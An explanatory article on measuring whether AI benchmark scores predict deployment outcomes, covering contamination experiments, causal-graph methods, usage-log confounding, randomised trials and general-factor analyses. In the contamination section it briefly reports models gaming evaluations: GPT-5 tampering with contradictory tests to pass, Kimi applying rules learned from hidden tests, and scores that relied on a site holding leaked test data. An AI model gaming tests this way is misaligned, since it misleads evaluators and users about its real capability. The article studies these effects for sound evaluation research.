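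The experiment used two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. Each adapter learned the answers to a different half of the tasks, with each training record repeated 32 times. Every task therefore has two scores, one from an adapter that saw its answer and one from an adapter that did not, and comparing them cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks.

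| Model and task type | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Effect (percentage points) | Effect after rewording | Effect after renaming tables or fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQLite | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQLite | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

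All twelve 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Without exposure, accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing, as it should be. Exposure helped Gemma more than three times as much as Mistral on SQLite but helped Mistral more on Python, so these results don't provide a standard correction for contaminated scores.

In the running example, Singh measured the arrow B → S in a setting where capability can't affect the score. This isolates the effect of exposure very well, but it doesn't show how exposure changes a test's power to separate strong models from weak ones, the change that reduced 70% to 60%. Singh also notes that the experiment does not estimate the average effect of contamination from ordinary web data. Because each half of the tasks has only one adapter, the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

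### Contaminated scores and altered tests

Other researchers have used ordinary benchmark questions, where skill can in principle help. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) reports an early and extreme result, in which training on leaked test data let models with 1.3 billion parameters outscore models with 65 billion on most tasks.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies performance jumped to its ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, performance fell back to that of uncontaminated models, which solved almost nothing because the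 largest had only 344 million parameters. The experiment therefore shows that a score can rise without capability, but not how contamination affects a model that is already good at mathematics.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found a case where test results and skill moved in opposite directions. They trained the models further on MATH's separate practice problems. Heavily contaminated models became worse at predicting the original test solutions because they forgot some of what they had memorised. Yet in 14 of 17 conditions, this training improved predictions on altered problems that the models had never seen.

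Rewording removed the gains in this experiment but not in LeakScale, probably because LeakScale's keys stayed the same in every version. A model could therefore use the memorised answer however the task was worded. Rewriting a benchmark may thus remove the benefit of memorised text but not of memorised facts. Chen and colleagues show mathematically that a new version of a test reduces the average squared bias only if its changes sufficiently offset the existing biases.

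Evidence about recent large models is less controlled. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) let four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with further questions from the same test and their answers, in one case reproducing a typing error. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with the reference solutions. ERNIE had the highest average score of the four across 20 benchmarks, at 85.2. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, it had the lowest, at 68.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

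ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score of 3.7% mainly reflects how many of the problems had leaked. The adjusted figure does not estimate ERNIE's capability, because the model might have solved many leaked questions unaided.

Qin and colleagues also tested two coding agents on 89 familiar tasks with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changed tasks may also be harder. Testing a model known to be unexposed to the original tasks could settle this, but the comparison didn't include one.

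More specific evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which checks an agent's work with hidden tests. An automatic judge found that on 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor did so on one task. Qin and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which Kimi K3.1 kept applying such a rule after a task file had changed to contradict it. A model that did this for a user would perform worse because of its benchmark training, so the arrow B → D can also represent harm.

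A score can also rise without any special training. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* discusses an experiment with programming tests that contradict each other, for example by requiring the same function call to return both 4 and 5. A model can pass only by tampering with the tests, and GPT-5 did so in 76% of cases. Some models' results on question-answering benchmarks fell by 15% when researchers blocked a website that held some of the test data.

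### Giving every model the same preparation

Developers can prepare a model for a type of test without using any of its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice data for each type of task, and both differences shrank to half a point. Fine-tuning only the older models produced advantages similar to those the newer models had at first.

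"Confounds" in the title refers to misleading comparisons between models, not to preparation being a common cause of the score and the deployment outcome. In the running example, with the release fixed, preparation affects only the score.

For MMLU, the newer models' advantage came largely from skill at multiple choice. It disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation. On two other benchmarks, the newer and older models were level until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which gave the newer models a lead of 11 to 12 points. Few users need a model that is good at choosing between four lettered options. Practice at school mathematics could be more useful to them, so whether this kind of preparation counts as an increase in capability depends on the work in deployment.

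Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such preparation legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and propose giving every model the same amount before a test. They compare it with training at altitude, which became common among athletes after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this proposal with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Equal preparation raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then agreed on average on about 88% of pairs of models instead of 76%.

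In the running example, equal preparation would make comparisons fair, but a high score would still mean only a 60% chance of success. Real benchmarks, however, agree more after equal preparation, which suggests that it can make their scores more informative, perhaps because one general ability then accounts for most of the differences in scores. This agreement doesn't show that the scores predict deployment. Users receive the model as the developer released it, without the additional fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing remains useful for judging a finished product. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also warns that on reasoning tasks, different practice data can produce substantially different results from the same model.

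### Studies that include real outcomes

None of these experiments on contamination and preparation measured both scores and deployment outcomes. They give good evidence that training on a benchmark can raise a score without a matching rise in skill, but they did not test the prediction that, among systems with equal scores, those trained on the benchmark do worse in deployment. Reiter calls experiments on real-world impact "currently very rare".

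The nearest evidence with real outcomes comes from *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), which studies critics, models that judge the work of coding agents. The paper tested how well critics predict which real code changes a project will accept and which code will survive. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a critic ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.48 for acceptance and 0.45 for survival, while critics trained with real-world data scored 0.64 to 0.69.

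The researchers conclude that passing a benchmark's tests is a poor guide to real outcomes. But the benchmark-trained critics did badly on the benchmark too. When they chose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench problem, they were right 45.6% of the time, while random choices were right 57.9% of the time. So they may have failed on real code partly because they were poor critics. The cases are also pieces of work rather than models, so the result can't show whether benchmark-trained models disappoint their users.

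METR's comparison of SWE-bench scores with maintainers' decisions includes a score and a realistic outcome for each model. But it does not measure how much each model was trained towards the benchmark, and five models are too few to separate the effect of that training from capability.

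## Working out deployment effects from records with hidden causes

Studies with real deployment outcomes are rare, but a company can have outcomes of its own. Suppose it records extra training (B), score (S), breadth of release (A) and deployment outcome (D) for every model. The mixed graph of these records,

B → S, B → A, S → A, A → D, S ↔ D

implies no conditional independence among the four variables, but it does imply the Verma constraint, which the company can use to check its assumptions. The same calculation also gives the effect of a wide release, without any measurement of capability (C).

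### The Verma constraint

For each breadth of release a and each level of training b, take the success rate at each score and average these rates over the scores of all models with that training:

Q(a, b) = Σₛ P(D success | B = b, S = s, A = a) · P(S = s | B = b)

The Verma constraint requires Q to be the same for every b. Checking this differs from comparing the plain success rates of trained and untrained models with the same release, because Q weights each score by its frequency among all models with the same training, not just those that got that release.

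| Extra training | Release | Success after a high score | Success after a low score | Share with a high score | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide | 70% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Yes | Wide | 60% | 40% | 75% | 55% |
| None | Narrow | 84% | 66% | 50% | 75% |
| Yes | Narrow | 78% | 66% | 75% | 75% |

The larger share of high scores and their lower value exactly cancel because the training does not change capability. The company's release rule does not affect any number in the table, since release is unrelated to capability among models with the same training and score. The rule only has to give both kinds of release a nonzero chance in every such group.

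### Fixing and the nested Markov model

Richardson and colleagues, who use this graph as their leading example, explain the constraint through an operation called fixing. To fix A, one removes the arrows into A and divides the probability of each record by P(A | B, S), the chance of that release for a model with that training and score. In practice, each model gets a weight of 1 / P(A | B, S), so models that got an unusual release for their score count for more. The remaining graph is

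B → S ↔ D ← A

B and D are m-separated, as they are when every model gets the same release, and their independence in the reweighted records is the Verma constraint. The reweighting is ordinary arithmetic on probabilities, so an analyst can do it without interpreting the graph causally.

A variable can be fixed only if none of its descendants is in its own district, which is a set of variables connected by two-headed edges. Here S and D form one district, and A and B are each alone in theirs. S cannot be fixed at first because it affects D through A and shares a hidden cause with D. Fixing A removes S's effect on D, so S can then be fixed.

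The nested Markov model of a graph is the set of distributions that satisfy every independence in the original graph and in all the graphs produced by permitted fixings. With four binary variables, the records have 15 free probabilities. M-separation in the original graph does not reduce this number, but the Verma constraint reduces it by two, one for each breadth of release.

Evans proved that, for variables with a finite number of values, the nested model includes every equality that holds regardless of what values the hidden variables can take. But it misses some inequalities. Suppose half the models in the reweighted records score high and half succeed, whatever their training and release. High scorers succeed and low scorers fail, except among models that had both extra training and a wide release, where high scorers fail and low scorers succeed. Q is 50% throughout, so the constraint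 holds. Yet no hidden cause could produce this pattern, for the same reason as in the example with four coins. Richardson and colleagues give an inequality for this graph that rules it out.

Nested models can also be hard to fit because they can need many parameters. *Sparse Nested Markov Models with Log-linear Parameters* (Shpitser, Evans and colleagues, 2013) describes a graph of five binary variables whose nested model needs 16 parameters, while two DAGs with edges between the same pairs need only 11. A method that favors models with fewer parameters may therefore choose a wrong DAG when data are scarce. The paper's alternative parameters measure interactions between variables, so an analyst can set the weaker ones to zero.

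### What a violation would reveal

If extra training raised the share of capable models from 50% to 60%, Q for trained models would be 60% under wide release and 78% under narrow release, compared with 55% and 75% for the others. The mismatch would reveal the missing arrow B → D. But a mismatch could also arise if any other assumption behind the graph's missing edges were wrong, and the constraint would not show which assumption had failed.

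A match is weaker evidence, because errors can cancel. If the company trained its weaker models and the training brought them up to the average, Q would be the same for both groups. In *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022) assume that such coincidences don't occur and prove that a match is then informative. In their example, smoking may cause heart disease by raising blood pressure, and unknown factors affect both smoking and heart disease. They add an "anchor", such as a history of high blood pressure. The resulting graph has the same form as the company's, with the anchor in place of training, smoking in place of the score, and blood pressure in place of release.

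Under these assumptions, a match supports two claims that critics of such analyses often doubt. In the company's case, the claims are that the score affects success only through the release and that no hidden cause links the release to the score or to success.

To detect the difference between 55% and 60% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the check would need about 1,500 widely released models in each group, even if release were random. With a few dozen models, a company could detect only large violations.

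### The effect of a wide release

Q is also the quantity that a manager needs before changing the release policy. If the graph is right, then

P(D success | do(A = a)) = Q(a, b)

for either value of b. Fixing A removes the company's release policy from the data, and do(A) removes it from the world. The two agree here because everything that influences the release, apart from training and score, is unrelated to the outcome. The effect is therefore identifiable, meaning that the available data determine it in every causal model that fits the graph.

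Working out the effect also requires a condition called positivity. For the company in the earlier example, it is enough that every combination of training and score leaves some chance of each kind of release. But the company released a model widely exactly when its score was high, so it had no success rate for low scorers with a wide release. Half of its untrained models had high scores, and 70% of those succeeded. If the other half had also been released widely, anywhere from none to all of them might have succeeded, so the overall success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) shows that most causal effects are not identifiable without some form of positivity.

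Suppose instead that high scorers get a wide release 90% of the time and low scorers 10% of the time. The expected numbers for 1,000 models without extra training are as follows.

| Score | Release | Models | Successes | Weight | Weighted models | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Wide | 450 | 315 | 1/0.9 | 500 | 350 |
| High | Narrow | 50 | 42 | 1/0.1 | 500 | 420 |
| Low | Wide | 50 | 20 | 1/0.1 | 500 | 200 |
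| Low | Narrow | 450 | 297 | 1/0.9 | 500 | 330 |

After weighting, the success rate is 55% for wide release and 75% for narrow release, so wide release lowers it by 20 percentage points. The raw rates are nearly equal, at 67.0% (335 of 500) for wide release and 67.8% (339 of 500) for narrow release, because capability again confounds the comparison.

The weighted estimate depends heavily on the 50 low scorers with a wide release, which are weighted to represent 500. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes combinations that can never occur from those that are merely absent from a sample. Under the 90% and 10% rule, every combination of score and release is possible, but a company with only 20 models has a 36% chance of seeing no low scorer with a wide release. In that case the effect is still identifiable in principle, but the company cannot estimate it without further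 assumptions.

We can also use the same graph to calculate the effect of changing the score. A faulty grader that passed every model would lead to a wide release 90% of the time, so 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 75% = 57% of models would succeed. If the grader failed every model, 73% would succeed. This calculation, from score to release and from release to success, is a case of the front-door formula, which works here even though the score and the outcome share a hidden cause.

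### Managers' unrecorded impressions

If managers' private impressions of the models influence the release and also predict success, the graph gains the edge A ↔ D. A then has a descendant in its own district, so it is no longer fixable, and the effect of release is not identifiable.

Two explanations fit the same records. In one, the managers' impressions had no bearing on success, and wide release lowers the success rate by 20 points. In the other, each model's success was settled in advance, so 67.4% of models would succeed under any release policy. The second explanation requires that, among models with equal scores, managers tended to give narrow releases to the ones that were going to succeed. The records don't rule this out, though it may seem unlikely.

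The records still set limits. Half of the untrained models got a wide release, and 67% of those succeeded. For the other half, the success rate under a wide release could be any number u from 0 to 1:

P(D success | do(A = wide)) = 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × u

The success rate lies between 0.335 and 0.835 under wide release, and between 0.339 and 0.839 under narrow release. Compared with narrow release, wide release could therefore lower success by up to 50.4 percentage points or raise it by up to 49.6. More data of the same kind would not narrow these ranges, because they reflect missing knowledge rather than chance variation.

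Records of models with extra training can help if the training changes which release a model gets, is still unrelated to the hidden causes of success, and affects success only through the release. Training is then called an instrumental variable. Under the same release rule, 70% of trained models get a wide release, and 41.5% of all trained models get one and succeed. The trained models' range for the success rate under wide release is therefore 0.415 to 0.715. The true rate has to lie in both groups' ranges, which narrows the answer to the trained models' range. The range for narrow release stays the same, and the sign of the effect remains unknown.

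### Bounds for a model without a trial

A similar gap arises when a developer has run a randomised trial of one model and then replaces it. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, calculate bounds on the effect of the new model from the old trial. They consider models that advise a decision-maker, such as a radiologist. The new model can process the old patients' scans, so its predictions for them are available, but nobody knows how the patients would have fared if their doctors had seen those predictions. The bounds depend on four assumptions:

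- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one.
- Doctors rely more on models with a better record for that type of patient. A better record therefore does no harm when the prediction is correct, and no good when it is wrong.
- For one neutral prediction, such as leaving the decision to the doctor, the model's record makes no difference. This assumption is optional, but it can tighten the bounds.
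- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

In one example, a patient has pneumonia, and a new model with a precision of 0.7 would have diagnosed it. Two models in the trial, with precisions of 0.8 and 0.9, also diagnosed pneumonia, but another, with a precision of 0.1, suggested bronchitis. Such a patient's outcome under the new model should be no better than under the 0.8 model, which doctors would trust more, and no worse than under the 0.1 model, which was wrong. Where the trial has no suitable comparison, the bound is set to the minimum or maximum outcome.

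Trial data can refute the first three assumptions. For example, the first would be false if patients did better on average with a wrong model than with a correct one. Trial data cannot prove the assumptions, because they also cover models that nobody has tried. An earlier framework by Chen and Oberst (2025) assumed that, for the same prediction, better overall performance always leads to better outcomes. Zhang and colleagues object that trust in a good model does harm when the model is wrong. In their simulations, taking into account whether individual predictions were correct could make the bounds more informative.

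The method suits diagnosis, where doctors can eventually establish the right answer for every patient and the prediction does not change that answer. Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so for them the first assumption would be hard even to state.

### Usage logs in which people choose the model

Companies have far more conversations than models, so usage logs are an attractive source of evidence. But people often choose which model to use. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and rates its summaries more favourably. That taste is a hidden common cause of the choice and the rating.

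The paper's graph has five variables: the recorded context X, the hidden state of the user U, the chosen model K, its output O, and the outcome Y. K, O and Y replace the paper's own letters so that A can stand for breadth of release. The user's state affects the choice of model and the outcome. The model affects the outcome only through its output, and the context can affect the choice, the output and the outcome.

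Jin and Syrgkanis combine a large log with two other sources. One is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, and the other is a simulator that reruns any of the models on stored contexts. They make five assumptions:

- **A1:** The experiment assigns models at random, independently of the user's state.
- **A2:** The simulator produces each output as often as the deployed model would, and only outputs that could occur in the experiment.
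- **A3:** For a given context, output and user state, the outcome has the same distribution in the log, in the experiment and after an intervention.
- **A4:** For a given context and model, the user's state does not affect the output.
- **A5:** The contexts in the experiment represent those in the target population. A different mix of contexts would call for additional methods.

Their main theorem states that the average outcome from using model k in context x is

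V(x, k) = Σₒ P(O = o | x, k) · r(x, o)

where r(x, o) is the experiment's average outcome for output o in context x. The simulator supplies the first factor. In the experiment, neither the model nor its output is related to the user's hidden state, so r(x, o) reflects all kinds of users and not just those who would have chosen the model. A3 carries these ratings over to a world in which everyone uses model k, and A5 permits averaging over contexts.

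For the models in the experiment, randomisation would be enough even without a simulator, because a company could compare the average outcomes of users assigned to each model. The simulator lets the company learn more from a small experiment, because a rating of one model's output can also inform the estimate for another model that produces something similar.

### When a log is enough by itself

Jin and Syrgkanis write that without randomisation "identification is impossible regardless of OBS size", where OBS is the log. Their own graph suggests that this is too strong. *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder* (2023) sets out conditions under which observational data identify an effect despite a hidden common cause. In this case, the output must carry the model's whole effect on the outcome, the context must account for anything that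 affects both the model choice and the output, and the context and model together must do so for the output and the outcome. The graph meets all three conditions. With enough overlap in the data, the log alone gives

P(y | do(k), x) = Σₒ P(o | x, k) Σₖ′ P(k′ | x) · P(y | x, k′, o)

An invented example illustrates the formula. Everyone asks the same question and gets either a short or a long answer. Half of the users are in a hurry and choose model 1 in 90% of cases, while the others choose it in 10%. Model 1 gives a short answer 80% of the time, and model 2 does so 20% of the time. Users in a hurry approve of 60% of short answers and 20% of long ones. The others approve of 80% of short answers and 90% of long ones.

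| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of short answers in the log | 62% | 78% |
| Approval of long answers in the log | 27% | 83% |
| Overall approval in the log | 55% | 82% |
| Approval if every user had this model | 67% | 58% |

Model 2 looks far better in the log, although model 1 would please more people. Each model accounts for half of the log, so the formula weights the two columns equally, which gives approval of 70% for short answers and 55% for long ones. Without an experiment, we then get the correct approval for both models, which is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 55% = 67% for model 1 and 58% for model 2.

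Now suppose model 1 always gives short answers and model 2 always gives long ones. The log shows approval of 62% for model 1 and 83% for model 2, while the true values are 70% and 55%. No user of model 2 rated a short answer, so the log is missing one of the numbers in the formula. From the log, model 1's value could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

The missing condition is overlap. *A Proof of the Front-Door Adjustment Formula* (2018) requires every combination of cause and intermediate variable, here model and output, to have a positive probability. Labels, multiple-choice answers and choices among a few tools may well satisfy this condition, but long text practically never does. With random sampling, both models may have a tiny chance of producing any particular 300-word summary, but no feasible log would contain the same summary from both. The text effectively identifies the model that wrote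 it, so all of its ratings come from people who chose that model.

*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) proves a related result, in which positivity fails because the recorded causes reveal the hidden confounder. In usage logs, the outputs instead reveal which model was chosen. The statement by Jin and Syrgkanis therefore holds in practice for long free-form outputs, but is not true of their graph in general.

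An analyst could restore overlap by replacing each text with a few features, such as its length and whether its code passes the tests. But the model would then have to affect the rating only through these features, and people may react to qualities that the analyst left out. The Verma constraint could provide a partial check if the log had an anchor. *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (2023) develops tests of this kind from two equivalent forms of the constraint. The context can rarely serve as the anchor, because it affects ratings directly. The order of models in a menu is a better candidate, if the company varied it at random and it affected ratings only through the choice of model. However, a random menu order already randomises the choice of model to a small degree.

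Both the theorem and the front-door formula fail if users react to a model's name or speed as well as its output. They also fail in longer conversations, as Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge, because a user's later messages depend on the user's state and affect what the model writes next. A direct comparison between randomly assigned groups remains valid in both cases.

### How much the log adds

Once the experiment has made the effect identifiable, a biased log can still reduce random error. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways to estimate how users will rate an output:

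| Method | Use of the log | Use of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-Only | None | Fits the ratings |
| OBS-Only | Fits the ratings | None |
| Representation-EXP | Learns a compact description of outputs | Fits the ratings to that description |
| Grounded | Fits a first estimate | Corrects the estimate |
| CVCI | Pools its ratings with the experiment's | Adds ratings and sets the log's weight |
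| CVCI-Residual | Fits a first estimate and helps correct it | Helps correct the estimate and sets the log's weight |

One benchmark used 48 difficult news articles and summaries of them from 20 systems, and a language model scored the summaries. Each method recommended a system for each article, and the method's regret was how far its choice fell short of the best one available. Across 48 combinations of data size, confounding and scoring rule, CVCI's regret averaged 4.8% above that of the best method for each combination. The average was 7.9% for both OBS-Only and Grounded, 8.8% for EXP-Only, and 77.6% for Representation-EXP.

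Under the simpler scoring rule and with 2,000 logged ratings, EXP-Only, which uses only randomised ratings, had a regret of 0.0170 with 20 of them, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 randomised ratings, EXP-Only's regret fell to 0.0121, and it was slightly ahead. The log therefore helped when the experiment was tiny, but a modest experiment removed most of its advantage.

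The other benchmark used stored patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified. The ranking of methods changed with the definition of a good patch. Representation-EXP did well when the score depended mostly on features such as a patch's size, but methods that relied more on the log overtook it when fixing the bug counted for more. Most differences between the leading methods were very small.

These results give little evidence of how inaccurate conclusions from real logs are. Jin and Syrgkanis created both the confounded logs and the experiments by resampling stored outputs, so they decided how strongly users' tastes influenced the choice of model. OBS-Only may have done well because this simulated confounding seldom changed which system looked best. Jin and Syrgkanis advise companies to confirm deployment decisions with a live randomised trial.

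### Randomised trials as a remedy

If the company assigned releases at random, it could compare success rates directly, whatever its managers thought of the models. Detecting the fall from 75% to 55% with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 90 models in each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number to about 150. Few companies have that many models, so trials usually randomise people instead and measure an effect on users of a particular model.

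Some problems common in AI studies also remain after randomisation. The guidelines warn that people in the control group may use a model on their own initiative, that colleagues may share its answers, and that the developer may update it during the study. They recommend keeping the version fixed, monitoring what participants actually use, and randomising whole teams or classes where members influence one another. Fixing the version makes the comparison cleaner, but that version may be out of date when the results appear. Bounds for untried models address this situation.

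A company can gain most of the benefit while keeping its release policy largely intact. It could hold a lottery in which high scorers have a 90% chance of a wide release and low scorers have a 10% chance. Managers' impressions could not influence the result, and every combination of score and release would remain possible. The company would also know the weights exactly, so the calculation that turned 67.0% and 67.8% into 55% and 75% would no longer depend on an untested assumption about how managers make decisions.

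## One general ability behind many benchmarks

So far the invented company has had one score for each model. Real developers report many scores, and models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If a single ability causes this pattern and also helps users, several benchmarks together should predict performance in deployment better than any one of them. An ADMG can't represent one hidden ability shared by many benchmarks, because each of its two-headed edges joins only two variables.

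### What pairwise edges lose

Suppose every model gets the same release and the company records three benchmark scores, S₁, S₂ and S₃. Capability (C) might affect all three. Or there might be three unrelated hidden causes, each behind a different pair: practice with multiple choice could raise S₁ and S₂, fluency in Python S₂ and S₃, and knowledge of chemistry S₁ and S₃. Latent projection gives the same ADMG in both cases:

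S₁ ↔ S₂, S₂ ↔ S₃, S₁ ↔ S₃

Every pair has an edge, so m-separation gives the company no independence to check.

Evans distinguishes these cases with mDAGs, short for marginalised DAGs. They replace two-headed edges with hyperedges, which can join any number of variables. Each hyperedge stands for a hidden variable that affects everything it joins and has no causes of its own. A single capability gives one hyperedge, {S₁, S₂, S₃}, while the three unrelated causes give {S₁, S₂}, {S₂, S₃} and {S₁, S₃}. Setting a score from outside, as a faulty grader does, removes that score from its hyperedges and leaves the other variables joined. Evans also proved that no fixed number of ordinary edge types could replace hyperedges, since thirteen types, for example, are too few for twelve variables.

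The two mDAGs permit different data. One cause behind all three scores permits any distribution, since the hidden variable could be a list of the three scores. Three pairwise causes are more restrictive and, as Evans notes, can't produce three fair coins that always match. S₁ and S₂ share only one hidden cause, so they are independent once it is fixed. Independent coins always match only if both results are certain, so that cause must determine S₁ by itself. By the same reasoning, the cause that S₁ shares with S₃ must also determine S₁ by itself. But the two causes are independent, so S₁ could never vary and couldn't be a fair coin.

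Real scores don't match perfectly, but similar reasoning limits how strongly they can correlate. If the cause that S₁ shares with S₂ explains 60% of the variance of S₁, the cause it shares with S₃ can explain at most 40%. The correlation between two scores is at most the average of the fractions of variance that their common cause explains in each. Summing over all pairs shows that the average correlation among n scores is at most 1/(n − 1), which is 1/2 for three scores. The limit holds whatever form the causal effects take, as long as no score affects another.

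*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. If each pair's correlation came from a separate cause, the average could be at most 0.09. Some causes must therefore affect many benchmarks at once, although they need not be abilities.

An mDAG isn't much more useful to the evaluator. A hyperedge that joins all the benchmarks and the deployment outcome (D) again permits any distribution. It also makes every smaller hyperedge inside it redundant, so the graph can't show both a general ability and a coding skill that matters for only two of the benchmarks. To learn more from the scores, an evaluator has to make assumptions about how the hidden cause works.

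### Tetrad conditions

Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in 1904 to explain why people's results on different cognitive tests all correlate positively. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Discovery*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the usual linear form of such a model. With a single factor F, it is

Sⱼ = λⱼF + eⱼ

The loading λⱼ measures how strongly benchmark j depends on the factor, and eⱼ is an error specific to that benchmark and unrelated to everything else. If every variable has a variance of 1, the correlation between two of them is the product of their loadings. Suppose the three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and deployment, now measured on a continuous scale, has a loading of 0.6.

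| Correlation with | S₂ | S₃ | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| S₂ | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| S₃ | | | 0.42 |

There are three ways to divide four variables into two pairs. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same number each time:

0.72 × 0.42 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.56 × 0.54 = 0.3024

This is the tetrad condition, which holds because every product contains each of the four loadings once. It means that 2 × 2 tables of correlations have a determinant of zero, as does the 3 × 3 table for a capability with two levels. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023) lists such rank constraints among the main principles for finding latent causes.

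If the condition holds and the model is right, the company can work out how much adding benchmarks would help. S₁ alone has a correlation of 0.54 with deployment. The best weighted average of all three scores reaches 0.56, and unlimited further benchmarks of the same kind could raise this to at most 0.60, which is deployment's loading. The remaining variation in deployment comes from causes that none of the benchmarks measure.

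Now suppose the correlation between S₁ and S₂ is 0.80 instead of 0.72. The first product rises to 0.336, so the condition fails. Perhaps S₁ and S₂ are more strongly correlated because both use multiple choice. But the same six correlations also fit a model with loadings of about 0.95, 0.84, 0.66 and 0.57, in which S₃ and deployment share an extra cause, such as the same software tools. Checking the condition can't separate these explanations because the correlation between S₁ and S₂ and the correlation between S₃ and deployment are in the same product.

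The two explanations give the same forecasts for models like those in the records, but different ones when something changes. If the format is responsible, a developer who trains a model on multiple-choice questions will raise S₁ and S₂ without helping users. If the tools are responsible, S₃ measures something useful that a general index would dilute. A fourth benchmark with a different format and different tools could settle the question. If the condition still fails when this benchmark replaces deployment, the format shared by S₁ and S₂ is responsible.

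Passing the test is weaker evidence for transfer than it may seem. If some developers train on the first benchmark's questions, and whether they do so is unrelated to their models' ability, S₁ becomes noisier and its loading falls, perhaps from 0.9 to 0.6. All three products fall to 0.2016 but remain equal. They can also remain equal if developers who prepare for one benchmark prepare for all of them, provided that preparation affects each score in proportion to its loading. The factor is then a mixture of ability and test preparation, and benchmark scores predict one another better than they predict performance in deployment.

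### What the general factor follows

Researchers disagree about how many factors are needed to explain scores on real benchmarks. Burnell and Hao (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling), but they had only 29 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu also found a single factor, but both analyses use data from Artificial Analysis, so neither independently confirms the other.

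Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks are meant to resemble paid work, including GDPval, which covers professional tasks. Zhu tested in two ways whether these economic benchmarks measure something distinct. First, Zhu checked whether they form a factor that explains more variance than random data would, and they did not. Second, Zhu predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven, using the 96 model configurations with complete results. For the four economic benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. This gain was small but statistically clear with linear methods, while with tree-based methods, which predicted less well, the simple average did better. Each economic benchmark was predicted partly from the other three, so the test doesn't show whether academic benchmarks alone could predict economic ones.

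One index therefore captures most of the differences between models on this leaderboard, but release date explains about half of the variance in Zhu's general factor. Newer models have better data, more computing power and better training methods, so they tend to improve at everything together. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

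A benchmark could therefore predict deployment performance well across several years of models but poorly between two models released in the same month. Buyers usually face the second comparison, so a correlation calculated over the whole leaderboard may make them too confident in the benchmark.

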